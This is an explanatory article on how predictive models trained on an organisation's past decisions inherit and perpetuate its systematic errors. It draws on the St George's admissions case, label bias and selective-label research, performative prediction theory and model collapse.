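# Models trained on their own past decisions: how institutional errors persist and how they can be detected

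## How a past decision becomes a training label

Banks, police forces, universities and online platforms keep records of their decisions about people, and many of them train predictive models on those records. The model then makes or guides the next round of decisions, which are added to the records and used to train the next version. This is an easy way to get a useful model if the old decisions were mostly right. But if they were wrong in some regular way, the model learns to repeat the mistake, and its mistakes pass the usual test because that test compares the model's output with the same records.

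An early, well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a computer program to do the first sift of applications. About three-quarters of applicants were rejected at that stage, and roughly 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen wanted to save labour and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how they chose, and adjusted the program until it chose in the same way. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

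The program also marked down women and people with non-European names. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass an office where an administrator was running the program, and asked to see one application scored twice. Higher scores were worse. According to *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), the applicant scored 19 when entered as a white man, which would lead to an interview, and 37 when entered as a non-white woman, which would not. The 18-point gap fits the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the later inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being female.

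Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview only because of their sex or racial origin.

### What the 90–95 per cent measured

In 1979 the assessors and the program both graded that year's applicants, and a famous figure compares their grades. Published accounts differ on what it measures. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the assessors 90 to 95 per cent of the time. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would stay just as high if the program marked every applicant five points more harshly. Agreement is the share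 of applicants who got the same verdict from both.

On either reading, the check compared the panel's decisions with those of a program that imitated the panel. It could show that the program would do roughly what the assessors would have done, but not whether the assessors chose well, because it used no separate information about how good the applicants were.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, explain that the program's negative weightings for women and non-Caucasians were meant to make its decisions resemble the earlier human ones. Without them, the program would have done worse on the check, because it would have matched a discriminating panel less closely, though perhaps not by much. Sixty refusals in 2,000 is 3 per cent of decisions, or 6 per cent if 60 other people got those interviews instead, and the program and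 panel already differed on 5 to 10 per cent (if the figure was a rate of agreement). A fair program and an unfair one could therefore have produced fairly similar results on the check.

Several people had a chance to catch the problem. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. The administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Internal reviewers later noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

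That answer treats an origin in past decisions as a defence. The British Medical Journal editorial makes a similar point, describing the program as "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". This is true, and it also means that comparing the program with the system could not expose the bias.

About 12 per cent of the school's students had non-European-sounding names, which looked reassuring next to 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. But as Lowry and Macpherson pointed out, such a percentage means little without the corresponding share among applicants, and nobody could get that figure at the time.

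### Case, decision, record, retraining

Franglen tuned his program by hand. A modern system fits its weights to the records automatically, but the target can be the same. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen describe a machine-learning system for PhD admissions in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. The system used historical admissions data to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Texas Standard reported that the department began using GRADE in 2013 and stopped in early 2020. In a public statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the department mentioned the "potential to encode bias" in such systems as a concern, not as a finding that GRADE had discriminated.

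The cycle that such systems enter has four steps.

1. **Case.** Someone applies for a loan, or a user uploads a post. The organisation reduces the case to a set of features, such as grades, income or the words in the post.
2. **Decision.** The model turns the features into a score, and a rule turns the score into a decision. In the simplest version, which Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, sets out, the rule is a single threshold: everyone above it gets a yes.
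3. **Record.** The organisation files the decision, together with whatever it later learns about the case.
4. **Retraining.** Engineers fit a new version of the model on data collected while the earlier version was in use. If they test it on a held-back portion of the same files, the test data come out of the same cycle as the training data.

This is a feedback loop because the model's outputs shape the data engineers next use to train or test it. If the new data would have been the same whatever the model had decided, there is no loop, however often engineers retrain the model.

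St George's fitted its program once, to human decisions. After 1982, its records of who reached an interview were records of the program's own choices. Anyone who refitted the program to those records in 1985 would have been fitting it to its own output, and would presumably have found even closer agreement than Franglen did in 1979.

The fourth step does not require training. An organisation can give a language model its written rules and a few similar past cases with their verdicts, then ask for a decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on seven models. In four of them, new decisions shifted towards the stored verdicts on close variants of the same request. Wrong verdicts planted among the stored cases carried over into the decisions of one model, DeepSeek, and neither of the two instructions the researchers tried removed the influence of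 stored verdicts on it. The researchers wrote the requests with an AI assistant and chose ones that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the results apply more to borderline cases than to ordinary requests. Even so, an old mistake can affect a new decision the same day, without any retraining that someone could inspect.

### True outcome and recorded label

The trouble at St George's came from confusing the true outcome with the recorded label. The **true outcome**, or ground truth, is the fact or the correct decision that the organisation wants the model to predict, whether or not anyone observes it. The **recorded label** is the entry in the organisation's files that the model learns to reproduce.

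Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe two simple models, one that predicts an event and one that predicts how a person would label something. A bank's model gives a 5 per cent chance that a person with certain characteristics will not repay. A spam filter gives a 99 per cent chance that a human would label an email with certain characteristics as spam. The difference hardly matters for spam, since people recognise it well enough, but it matters a great deal when the labels are the decisions of a prejudiced medical school panel.

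Each target has its own measure of success. The **agreement rate** is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the recorded label. Accuracy, in the sense that an applicant would care about, is the share in which it matches the true outcome. If Ŷ is the model's output, L the recorded label and Y the true outcome, then

agreement rate = P(Ŷ = L)  and  accuracy = P(Ŷ = Y).

The two measures are certain to be equal only when L and Y are the same in every case. An organisation can compute the first from its own files but often cannot compute the second, so it reports the first as if it were the second. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that the training data serve as ground truth, so models trained on tainted examples would seem to perform well under standard evaluation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that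 bias in the historical data can then pass into the model "with a false claim of fairness".

Sometimes the true outcome is hard to establish even in principle. Barocas mentions two possible outcomes: what an objective assessment should have been, and how someone would have performed under non-discriminatory circumstances. The files at St George's would not have contained either one for the applicants it refused.

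Mistakes in the recorded label can also be random or systematic. Random slips, such as an assessor misreading a grade or a moderator clicking the wrong button, go in both directions and have little to do with the features of the case, so a model fitted to thousands of records mostly averages them out. Franglen's hope was reasonable for these mistakes, because a program applies the same rule to everyone. An **institutional error** is a systematic mistake in an organisation's decisions, such as marking down the same kind of applicant year after year. Because this mistake forms a pattern in the records, a model tends to learn it instead of averaging it out.

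So automation can remove the disagreements between assessors, which are a useful warning sign, and keep the error they share. When two assessors differ over the same form, at least one of them is wrong, and somebody may ask which. If a program gives the same answer every time, there is no disagreement to investigate. Its answers are self-consistent, meaning that they match its own earlier outputs or records it helped to produce. This doesn't show that they are correct, since a rule that rejected every applicant from one town would also be self-consistent.

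### How the decision gets into the data

The most direct route is to use the decision itself as the label. On an online platform, a moderator removes a post, the system stores it as a violation, and the next classifier learns to flag similar posts. St George's and GRADE worked this way too. The organisation then has a label for every case, but each label is somebody's judgement.

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers use the term **selective labels** for outcomes that are observed only after certain decisions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning, examines it in hospitals, where a diagnostic label depends on a clinician's decision to order the test. The same problem arises in bail decisions, since nobody learns whether a defendant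 who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released. The labels in these cases can be accurate, but they cover only the people selected by earlier decisions.

In policing, the decision about where to patrol determines how much crime gets recorded, so extra patrols can increase recorded crime even if offending stays the same. A street without patrols looks the same in the data as a street without crime. The missing records are harder to see than those in credit because police have no list of unrecorded crimes, whereas a lender can at least count the applicants it turned away.

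Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by the part of the decision process that the decision feeds back into. They reviewed 24 papers and arrived at five types:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who turns up to be judged | a group with low admission rates stops applying |
| Individual | the person's actual characteristics | recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
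| Feature | the measured characteristics | a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | the outcome itself | a higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| ML model | the data used to train or test the model | a lender gets repayment data only on loans it made |

Credit and policing are both classed as ML model loops here because in each, the decision controls what enters the dataset. This describes the structure fairly, but it overlooks that labels are visibly missing from credit data, while crime counts in policing data are misleadingly low.

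In the outcome loop, the model changes the fact as well as the record of it. Prediction that changes the data it is later judged on is called **performative prediction**. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples that show it can work in either direction. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will be readmitted can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission, which makes the forecast look wrong.

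Some feedback loops reduce errors. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system started out underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 50,000 steps the error shrank to around zero, because every round added new information about what the users liked. This result depends largely on the simulation's assumption that the information is accurate. A medical school that records only its own admissions decisions gets no such correction from the applicants it rejects.

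A model can also supply its own labels, with no official or event in between. Engineers run a model on unlabelled material, keep its outputs as **pseudo-labels**, and train a model on them. If the new model has the same design as the old one, this is **self-distillation**. Something similar happens when text generated by earlier language models goes into the training data of later ones. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses that case with the same ideas it applies to a video platform whose watch-time predictions influence what people watch. If engineers keep every pseudo-label unchanged, the model that produced them agrees with 100 per cent of them before any retraining, even if they are all wrong.

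## What a model learns when the target is a past decision

A model that matches the records in every case is exactly as accurate as the records. One that matches them less often may be more accurate than the records or less accurate, within limits that are simple to calculate.

### How much accuracy an agreement rate allows

Suppose a benefits office made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and got 100 of them wrong. A model trained on those decisions gives the opposite answer in 50 of the cases. If the office was wrong in all 50, the model gets 950 cases right. If the office was right in all 50, the model repeats the 100 old mistakes, adds 50 of its own, and gets 850 right.

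In general, let e be the share of cases the institution got wrong, d the share in which the model disagrees with it, and x the share in which both things happen. Then

accuracy = 1 − e − d + 2x.

The overlap x can be anything from zero to the smaller of e and d (provided e + d is no more than 1), so

1 − e − d ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |e − d|.

In the benefits office example, a 95 per cent agreement rate is therefore consistent with the model being anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent accurate. The model is more accurate than the office only if the office was wrong in more than half of the 50 cases where they disagree. To know whether it was, somebody would have to find out the true outcomes in those cases.

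A perfect model would disagree with the office on the 100 wrong decisions and so score 90 per cent agreement. Engineers who choose models by agreement rate would instead pick an exact copy of the office, which would score 100 per cent agreement but be only 90 per cent accurate.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) produced this kind of wrong ranking with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth and made a second, biased set by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average. They then trained models on the biased scores. One model used embeddings, which turn a text into a long list of numbers, and another used only 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant,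 such as past coursework. The embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately, but the criteria model's predictions were closer to the original scores.

The embedding model did better on the biased scores because the embeddings contained information about the applicant's sex. The researchers had left sex out of the structured data, but a model using the embeddings could distinguish a man's application from a woman's 99.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 81.3 per cent after they removed names, pronouns and similar clues. They estimated that about 91 per cent of the gap they had added between men and women passed into the model's scores. At the largest bias, admitting the top 20 per cent would have admitted almost no women. The "true" scores are also human judgements, so the experiment shows what happens to an added bias but not whether the officers' own scoring was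 right.

### Predicting the decision or predicting the outcome

A model that predicts an institution's biased decisions inherits the bias, but a model that predicts the outcome among the cases the institution selected can reverse it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) distinguishes biased training data from a biased sample and states that the system will reproduce the bias in both cases. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this is wrong for an important class of biased samples.

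The main example is a police officer deciding whether to search a pedestrian for contraband. The officer can see features that go into the records, such as the person's age and the location, and some that don't, such as the person's behavior. The officer searches a white pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband, given everything the officer can see, is at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officer's bias. The model's developers see only the recorded features, and they learn whether someone carried contraband only if an officer searched that person.

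The following numbers are invented, but they follow this model. Take 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians whose records look identical. In each group:

- 600 behave calmly, and 5 per cent of them carry contraband (30 people)
- 300 seem nervous, and 20 per cent carry it (60 people)
- 100 act furtively, and 50 per cent carry it (50 people)

The true rate is therefore 14 per cent in both groups. Officers search white pedestrians if the chance is at least 30 per cent, so they search the 100 furtive ones and find contraband on 50. For Black pedestrians the threshold is 15 per cent, so officers search the nervous ones as well, and find contraband on 110 of 400. The developers can now train a model in three ways:

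| What the model predicts | Training cases | Score for white pedestrians | Score for Black pedestrians | Officers' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether officers searched | everyone | 10% | 40% | inherited |
| Whether the person had contraband | searched people only | 50% | 27.5% | reversed |
| Whether officers searched and found contraband | everyone | 5% | 11% | inherited |

The reversal occurs because officers saw behaviour that the records omit. They searched only the most suspicious white pedestrians and found contraband on half of them, so the model gives every white pedestrian with the same record a score of 50 per cent. They applied a lower threshold to Black pedestrians, which added many less suspicious people to the data and reduced the success rate for that group. If officers had searched all 1,000 Black pedestrians, the model would have given them the correct score of 14 per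 cent. A police force that followed this model would search white pedestrians first, although the two groups carry contraband equally often.

When the developers count everyone officers didn't search as having no contraband, the 11 per cent figure for Black pedestrians is fairly close to the truth. The harm comes from the 5 per cent figure for white pedestrians, which is too low because most of the contraband they carried never entered the records.

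The same reasoning applies to hiring, except that bias produces fewer labels for the disadvantaged group. A manager who demands more of Black applicants hires fewer of them, and those he or she hires tend to be stronger in ways the files don't show. A model trained on employees' performance will then overestimate Black applicants, while one trained on who got hired will learn the manager's higher standard.

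Reversal depends on several conditions. Officers must base their searches partly on features that aren't recorded. Otherwise, the people they search would be no different from others with the same recorded features, and the officers' bias would not affect the model's prediction. Officers must also report finds honestly, since planted evidence would put their bias directly into the outcome. If the model can't use race or infer it from other features, the effect can go in either direction.

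Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the hidden information, and simulated different levels of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. The results matched the theory for all three targets. Because the bias was simulated, the results support the mechanism but don't show how biased New York's officers were.

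### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

The police example assumes that a search reveals the truth about the person searched, but many labels are less reliable. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between recorded labels and true outcomes that differs between groups. In the earlier notation, P(L = Y) is higher for one group than for another. The paper points out that data alone can't establish label bias, because it depends on what the model was supposed to predict.

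Errors in the target can come from human judgement, as at St George's, or from a poor proxy, meaning a label that measures something other than the true outcome. Li and colleagues describe an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs to stand for their needs. Black patients often cost less than white patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm gave priority to healthier white patients. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) add in *Ground(less) Truth* that a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health, which makes cost a worse proxy for need. A label that measures the right thing can still be less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

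Selective labels, as in the police example, are a separate problem. More labels from the same process don't solve any of these problems. If reviewers mark one group two points too low on average, training on 100,000 files instead of 100 only gives the model a more precise estimate of that penalty.

Moderately biased labels can even produce a model that rejects everyone in a group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers a setting in which the best available rule is right about two-thirds of the time. Suppose this rule would accept 90 applicants from a disadvantaged group, of whom 60 are qualified and 30 are not. If reviewers wrongly record 20 of the 60 as unqualified, the 90 have 50 negative labels and 40 positive ones. The model that best fits these labels rejects all 90, along with the rest of the group. This happens when reviewers mislabel more than 15 of the 60.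 The paper's results assume unlimited data, so a larger sample wouldn't change this threshold.

A fairness constraint can provably repair the damage if it requires the model to accept the same share of positively labelled people in both groups. The proof assumes that the same share of each group is qualified, that the best rule makes errors equally often in both, that the advantaged group is large enough, and that the labels are not too noisy. An organisation can't confirm the first two assumptions from its biased records, so it would need another source of evidence.

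Li and colleagues studied what happens when developers collect labels to make a model fairer. They started with census data on who earned over $50,000 and simulated a true outcome in which women and men qualified at the same rate. They then used a method called fair active learning to choose which people to label next, starting from 10 and adding up to 200. The gap in accuracy between women and men shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the simulated truth. Under the recorded labels, the model also appeared to serve women better than men, so the method was correcting the gap in the wrong direction.

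A similar pattern appeared in 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. As labels accumulated, the gap between tweets in African American English and other tweets approached zero when measured against those labels, but widened when measured against a more careful set. The researchers deliberately tested a worst case by using the label from the most biased worker available for each tweet.

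A model can be biased, however, even when its labels are not. Amazon once built a hiring tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", and people usually blame the company's past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If a model has no data on a job-relevant trait that is more common in one sex, it may use sex as a stand-in even if its labels are perfect, so replacing the labels would not fix the problem.

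### When past decisions make good labels

Despite these problems, an expert's decision is sometimes the best evidence available. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a child-abuse hotline where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. This target misses children who are at risk but whose families need a different kind of help, and there is no outcome for reports that nobody investigated.

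The researchers trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions and looked for cases it could predict with near certainty. They discarded those where the prediction depended on only one or a few workers. They used the workers' decision as the label for the remaining cases and the recorded outcome for all other cases. The model trained on these combined labels was significantly more precise on high-risk cases that the removal label had missed.

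They prove that this method helps if, in the cases where experts are consistent, their decisions are closer to the truth than the recorded outcomes are. But experts may also be consistent because they share a prejudice, and the researchers acknowledge that records of decisions don't show which is the case. The method filters out milder biases because it uses only nearly unanimous decisions, but it would not filter out a policy of always rejecting a certain kind of case. So the argument from expertise is strongest where there is an independent reason to think the experts know the answer.

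Consistency also has value in itself. A working paper co-written by the economist Mullainathan describes courts in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. A model of past decisions would make such a system more predictable, but it may consistently apply a discriminatory rule, as happened at St George's.

There is good evidence that such a model can also be more accurate than the people it imitates. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict which defendants New York judges would jail before trial, without using any data on how defendants later behaved. They then simulated jailing more of the defendants seen by the most lenient judges, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. The next most lenient group of judges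 jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and reduced "crime", mainly missed court appearances, by 9.9 per cent. In the simulation, the same increase in jailing reduced it by 13.4 per cent. Models of individual judges also outperformed the real judges, so the improvement can't come only from pooling many opinions. The judges seem to have been reacting to things in the courtroom that misled them, and the model averaged these reactions out.

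Still, a model that imitated the judges achieved only about half the gain of one that predicted defendants' behaviour directly. The judges' systematic mistakes presumably account for part of the difference.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, works out when a model will correct a bias and when it will preserve it. In his setting, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Suppose candidates from a familiar background pass 40 per cent of interviews and those from an unfamiliar background pass 60 per cent, but the recruiter prefers the familiar ones. The model learns to predict who received an offer, and anyone the recruiter didn't interview counts as a failure.

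If the recruiter picks the unfamiliar candidate in 30 rounds out of 100, unfamiliar candidates get 18 offers and familiar ones get 28. The model then always picks the familiar candidate, and its pass rate is 40 per cent, below the recruiter's 46 per cent. If the recruiter picks the unfamiliar candidate in 45 rounds, unfamiliar candidates get 27 offers and familiar ones get 22. The model then always picks the unfamiliar candidate, and its pass rate is 60 per cent, above the recruiter's 49 per cent. The recruiter's inconsistency worked like a small experiment that showed how the less favoured candidates would do.

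Training models on past decisions complicates the case for expert consistency. A recruiter who always makes the same choice about similar candidates leaves no evidence of what would have happened under the other choice. Cowgill proves that a model trained on such a recruiter's decisions reproduces the recruiter's bias while fitting the data very well. Models fit less well to data that would let them correct a bias, so engineers who look for high agreement between a model and past decisions will tend to avoid such data.

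Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. In randomly selected cases, a model trained to predict who would pass the company's interviews overrode the human screeners. Candidates whom the model chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass than those whom both chose. Once hired, they were also more productive. The gains came from people without the usual credentials, particularly those whom the screeners had judged inconsistently in the past. But replacing the screeners with a model removes their inconsistency, so the next version will have fewer of these accidental experiments to learn from.

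## What repeated retraining converges to

When engineers repeatedly retrain a model on records it helped produce, an error can grow, fade or persist. The outcome depends largely on how much of each new label comes from sources other than the model, and on whether those sources are accurate.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped the usual machine learning assumption that the data would be the same whichever model an organisation used. They introduced a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would appear if an organisation deployed a model with settings θ. For example, a bank's interest rates affect who defaults, so a credit model that led to different rates would have produced different repayment data.

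Engineers usually cope with such changes by retraining. In the theory, each new version is the model with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on the data that the previous version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues use the term "repeated risk minimisation" for repeatedly retraining a model to minimise its loss on the data that the previous version produced. A model is **performatively stable** if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is **performatively optimal** if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that other model would produce.

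The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends partly on what people predict. There are two types of coin, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The actual chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

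If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads for the first type of coin, and 75 per cent of those coins land heads. The optimal model, with θ = 1/3, predicts 83 per cent, but only 77 per cent land heads. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If engineers retrained on the optimal model's data, θ would drop to 0.267 and then approach 0.25 with further retraining.

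A model's loss can therefore fall because the model fits the world better, or because the world has changed to suit the model. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first learning and the second steering. Neither term refers to the true outcome. If the loss measures disagreement with an organisation's records, an optimal model is one whose use produces the records that are easiest to predict.

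### Converging to the worst model

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey describes a simple test for stability. Engineers collect data under the current model, fit the best model they can to those data, and check whether it beats the one in use. If the current model is stable, the new one never beats it. But engineers can't use this test to learn how another model would perform on the data it would produce if deployed, because those data don't exist yet. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

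Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple version of their example, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1. Deploying it makes every case equal to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. If θ = 0 is deployed, every case has z = 0 and the loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. From any other starting point, choosing the model with the lowest loss on the current data multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so repeated retraining converges to 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0.

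Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but their bound can be too loose to help. In this example, it allows the optimal model to be up to 1.5 away from the stable one, but no model in the range is more than 1 away. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does mean that engineers can't treat convergence as evidence that a model is good.

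### When retraining converges at all

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. A small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data, a small change in the data must cause only a small change in the slope of the loss, and the loss must rise steeply on either side of its minimum. Specifically, the first two effects multiplied together must be smaller than the steepness of that rise. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round.

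If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Abrupt changes in outcomes are common where organisations act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to pupils whose predicted score is below a cut-off. A pupil's likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at that score.

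Their main result, from February 2026, avoids the problem by using several models. Some learning methods guarantee that their average loss over time will be close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If engineers use one of these methods and then choose at random among the models it has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions. In the jumping example, retraining on all the data so far instead of the latest batch is enough to make the models approach 1/2, which is also the optimal prediction.

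A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), looks for such mixtures while deploying as few models as possible. It notes that a single stable model, even if one exists, can be very hard to compute when the model's influence is strong. The mixtures are stable in the same sense as before, so nobody has a reason to retrain. Farina and Perdomo point out, however, that they need not be optimal.

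### The part of the label the model does not influence

Hardt, who co-wrote the original paper, asked in July 2026 what retraining converges to when the model strongly influences its own labels. The answer comes from a short formula. Suppose the average recorded label for cases with features x is

αf\*(x) + βf(x),

where f(x) is the deployed model's prediction and f\*(x) is the **stable signal**, the part of the label that doesn't depend on the model. The numbers α and β say how much each part counts. For example, assessors might score applicants out of 100 after seeing the model's suggestion, giving 10 per cent weight to their own opinion and 90 per cent to the suggestion.

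If engineers minimise squared error, the best prediction for a case is the average label of cases like it. The next model is therefore

fₜ₊₁ = αf\* + βfₜ.

A model that retraining leaves unchanged must satisfy f = αf\* + βf, which gives f = αf\*/(1 − β). Each round multiplies the model's difference from this fixed point by β, so retraining converges if β is between −1 and 1.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the fixed point is exactly f\*, the assessors' own opinion. If they think an applicant deserves 60 and the first model outputs 40, later versions output 42, 43.8, 45.4 and so on. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error takes 22 rounds to fall to about a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). That is nearly two years for an organisation that retrains every month, and 22 years for one that retrains annually.

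The fixed point equals the stable signal here only because the weights α and β add up to 1. If α were 0.1 and β were 0.8, the model would settle at half the stable signal. It would still rank applicants in the right order, but a school that rejected everyone scoring below 50 would reject far too many.

If β is above 1, people overreact to the model and its predictions run away. Engineers can prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that they normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Adding a penalty of δf² to the squared error changes the update to

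fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ),

and the fixed point to αf\*/(1 + δ − β). With α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, the unpenalised model moves 20 per cent further from its fixed point every round. A penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the distance shrink by 20 per cent instead, and the model settles at a third of the stable signal. Hardt also proves that rescaling the model to a fixed size after each round recovers the right ranking for any positive strength of feedback, from almost any starting model.

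The ranking can still go wrong if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others. Suppose two equally good videos would each get one minute of viewing without the model's influence. If β is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the formula gives stable predictions of two and five minutes. Retraining would make the second video look better only because its audience follows recommendations more readily. This doesn't happen with the assessors, even if they rely on the model more for some applicants, as long as the two weights add up to 1 for every applicant.

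In the extreme case, the assessors copy the model's suggestion, so α = 0 and β = 1. The update becomes fₜ₊₁ = fₜ, and every starting model is a fixed point. Whether the model is good or bad, retraining leaves it unchanged, and it agrees perfectly with the records. In other cases, three successive models are enough to estimate β if the formula holds exactly, but that doesn't work here because the models are identical.

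### When the stable signal is wrong

Hardt's examples of a stable signal include the quality of a video. The paper concludes that if a click depends 90 per cent on where the platform displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. This is encouraging for a platform whose users can recognise quality.

However, the formula requires only that the stable signal doesn't depend on the model, so the signal can be wrong. Suppose the assessors mark women five points too low when they use their own judgement. The penalty is then part of f\*, and the formula implies that retraining converges to f\*. This is an inference from Hardt's result that the paper doesn't make itself.

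Even if the first model were perfect, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 the second version would mark women half a point too low, and after 22 rounds the penalty would be about 4.5 points. Each new version would fit the latest records better than the version it replaced, so the engineers would see the growing error as an improvement.

Retraining can also remove an error if the assessors stop making it. Hardt proves that when the stable signal moves to a new value and stays there, retraining moves the model toward that value. If the assessors stopped penalising women, a model that had learned the full five-point penalty would still deduct half a point from women's scores after 22 rounds of retraining. The more weight the assessors gave to the model's suggestions, the longer the old penalty would last.

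### Fresh data and model collapse

The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. The stable signal is fresh text from the source the model should imitate, and the generated text is the model's influence on its own training data. If engineers use only fresh text and output from the latest model, each round multiplies the model's error by the generated share of the data. With one-tenth fresh text, the error falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds, as it did with the assessors.

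The error still goes to zero if the fresh share declines slowly enough, as with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on decline too fast, and half the starting error never goes away.

Recovery is much slower if engineers keep all the old data. Suppose they add r units of fresh data and g units of generated data each round. Hardt shows that the error remaining after t rounds is of order t^(−r/(r+g)). The current model already matches the accumulated data, so adding its output leaves the data the same on average. But it also makes the dataset bigger, so the next fresh batch counts for less.

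If r = 1, g = 9 and the collection starts at 10 units, a tenth of each addition is fresh, and about 76 per cent of the error remains after 22 rounds. Reducing the error to a tenth of its original size would take more than ten billion rounds. If half of each addition were fresh, it would take about 126 rounds.

This seems to contradict the usual advice about model collapse, the worry that generative models will deteriorate as output from earlier models fills their training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that keeping old data prevents it. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on real stories rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers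 kept all the stories.

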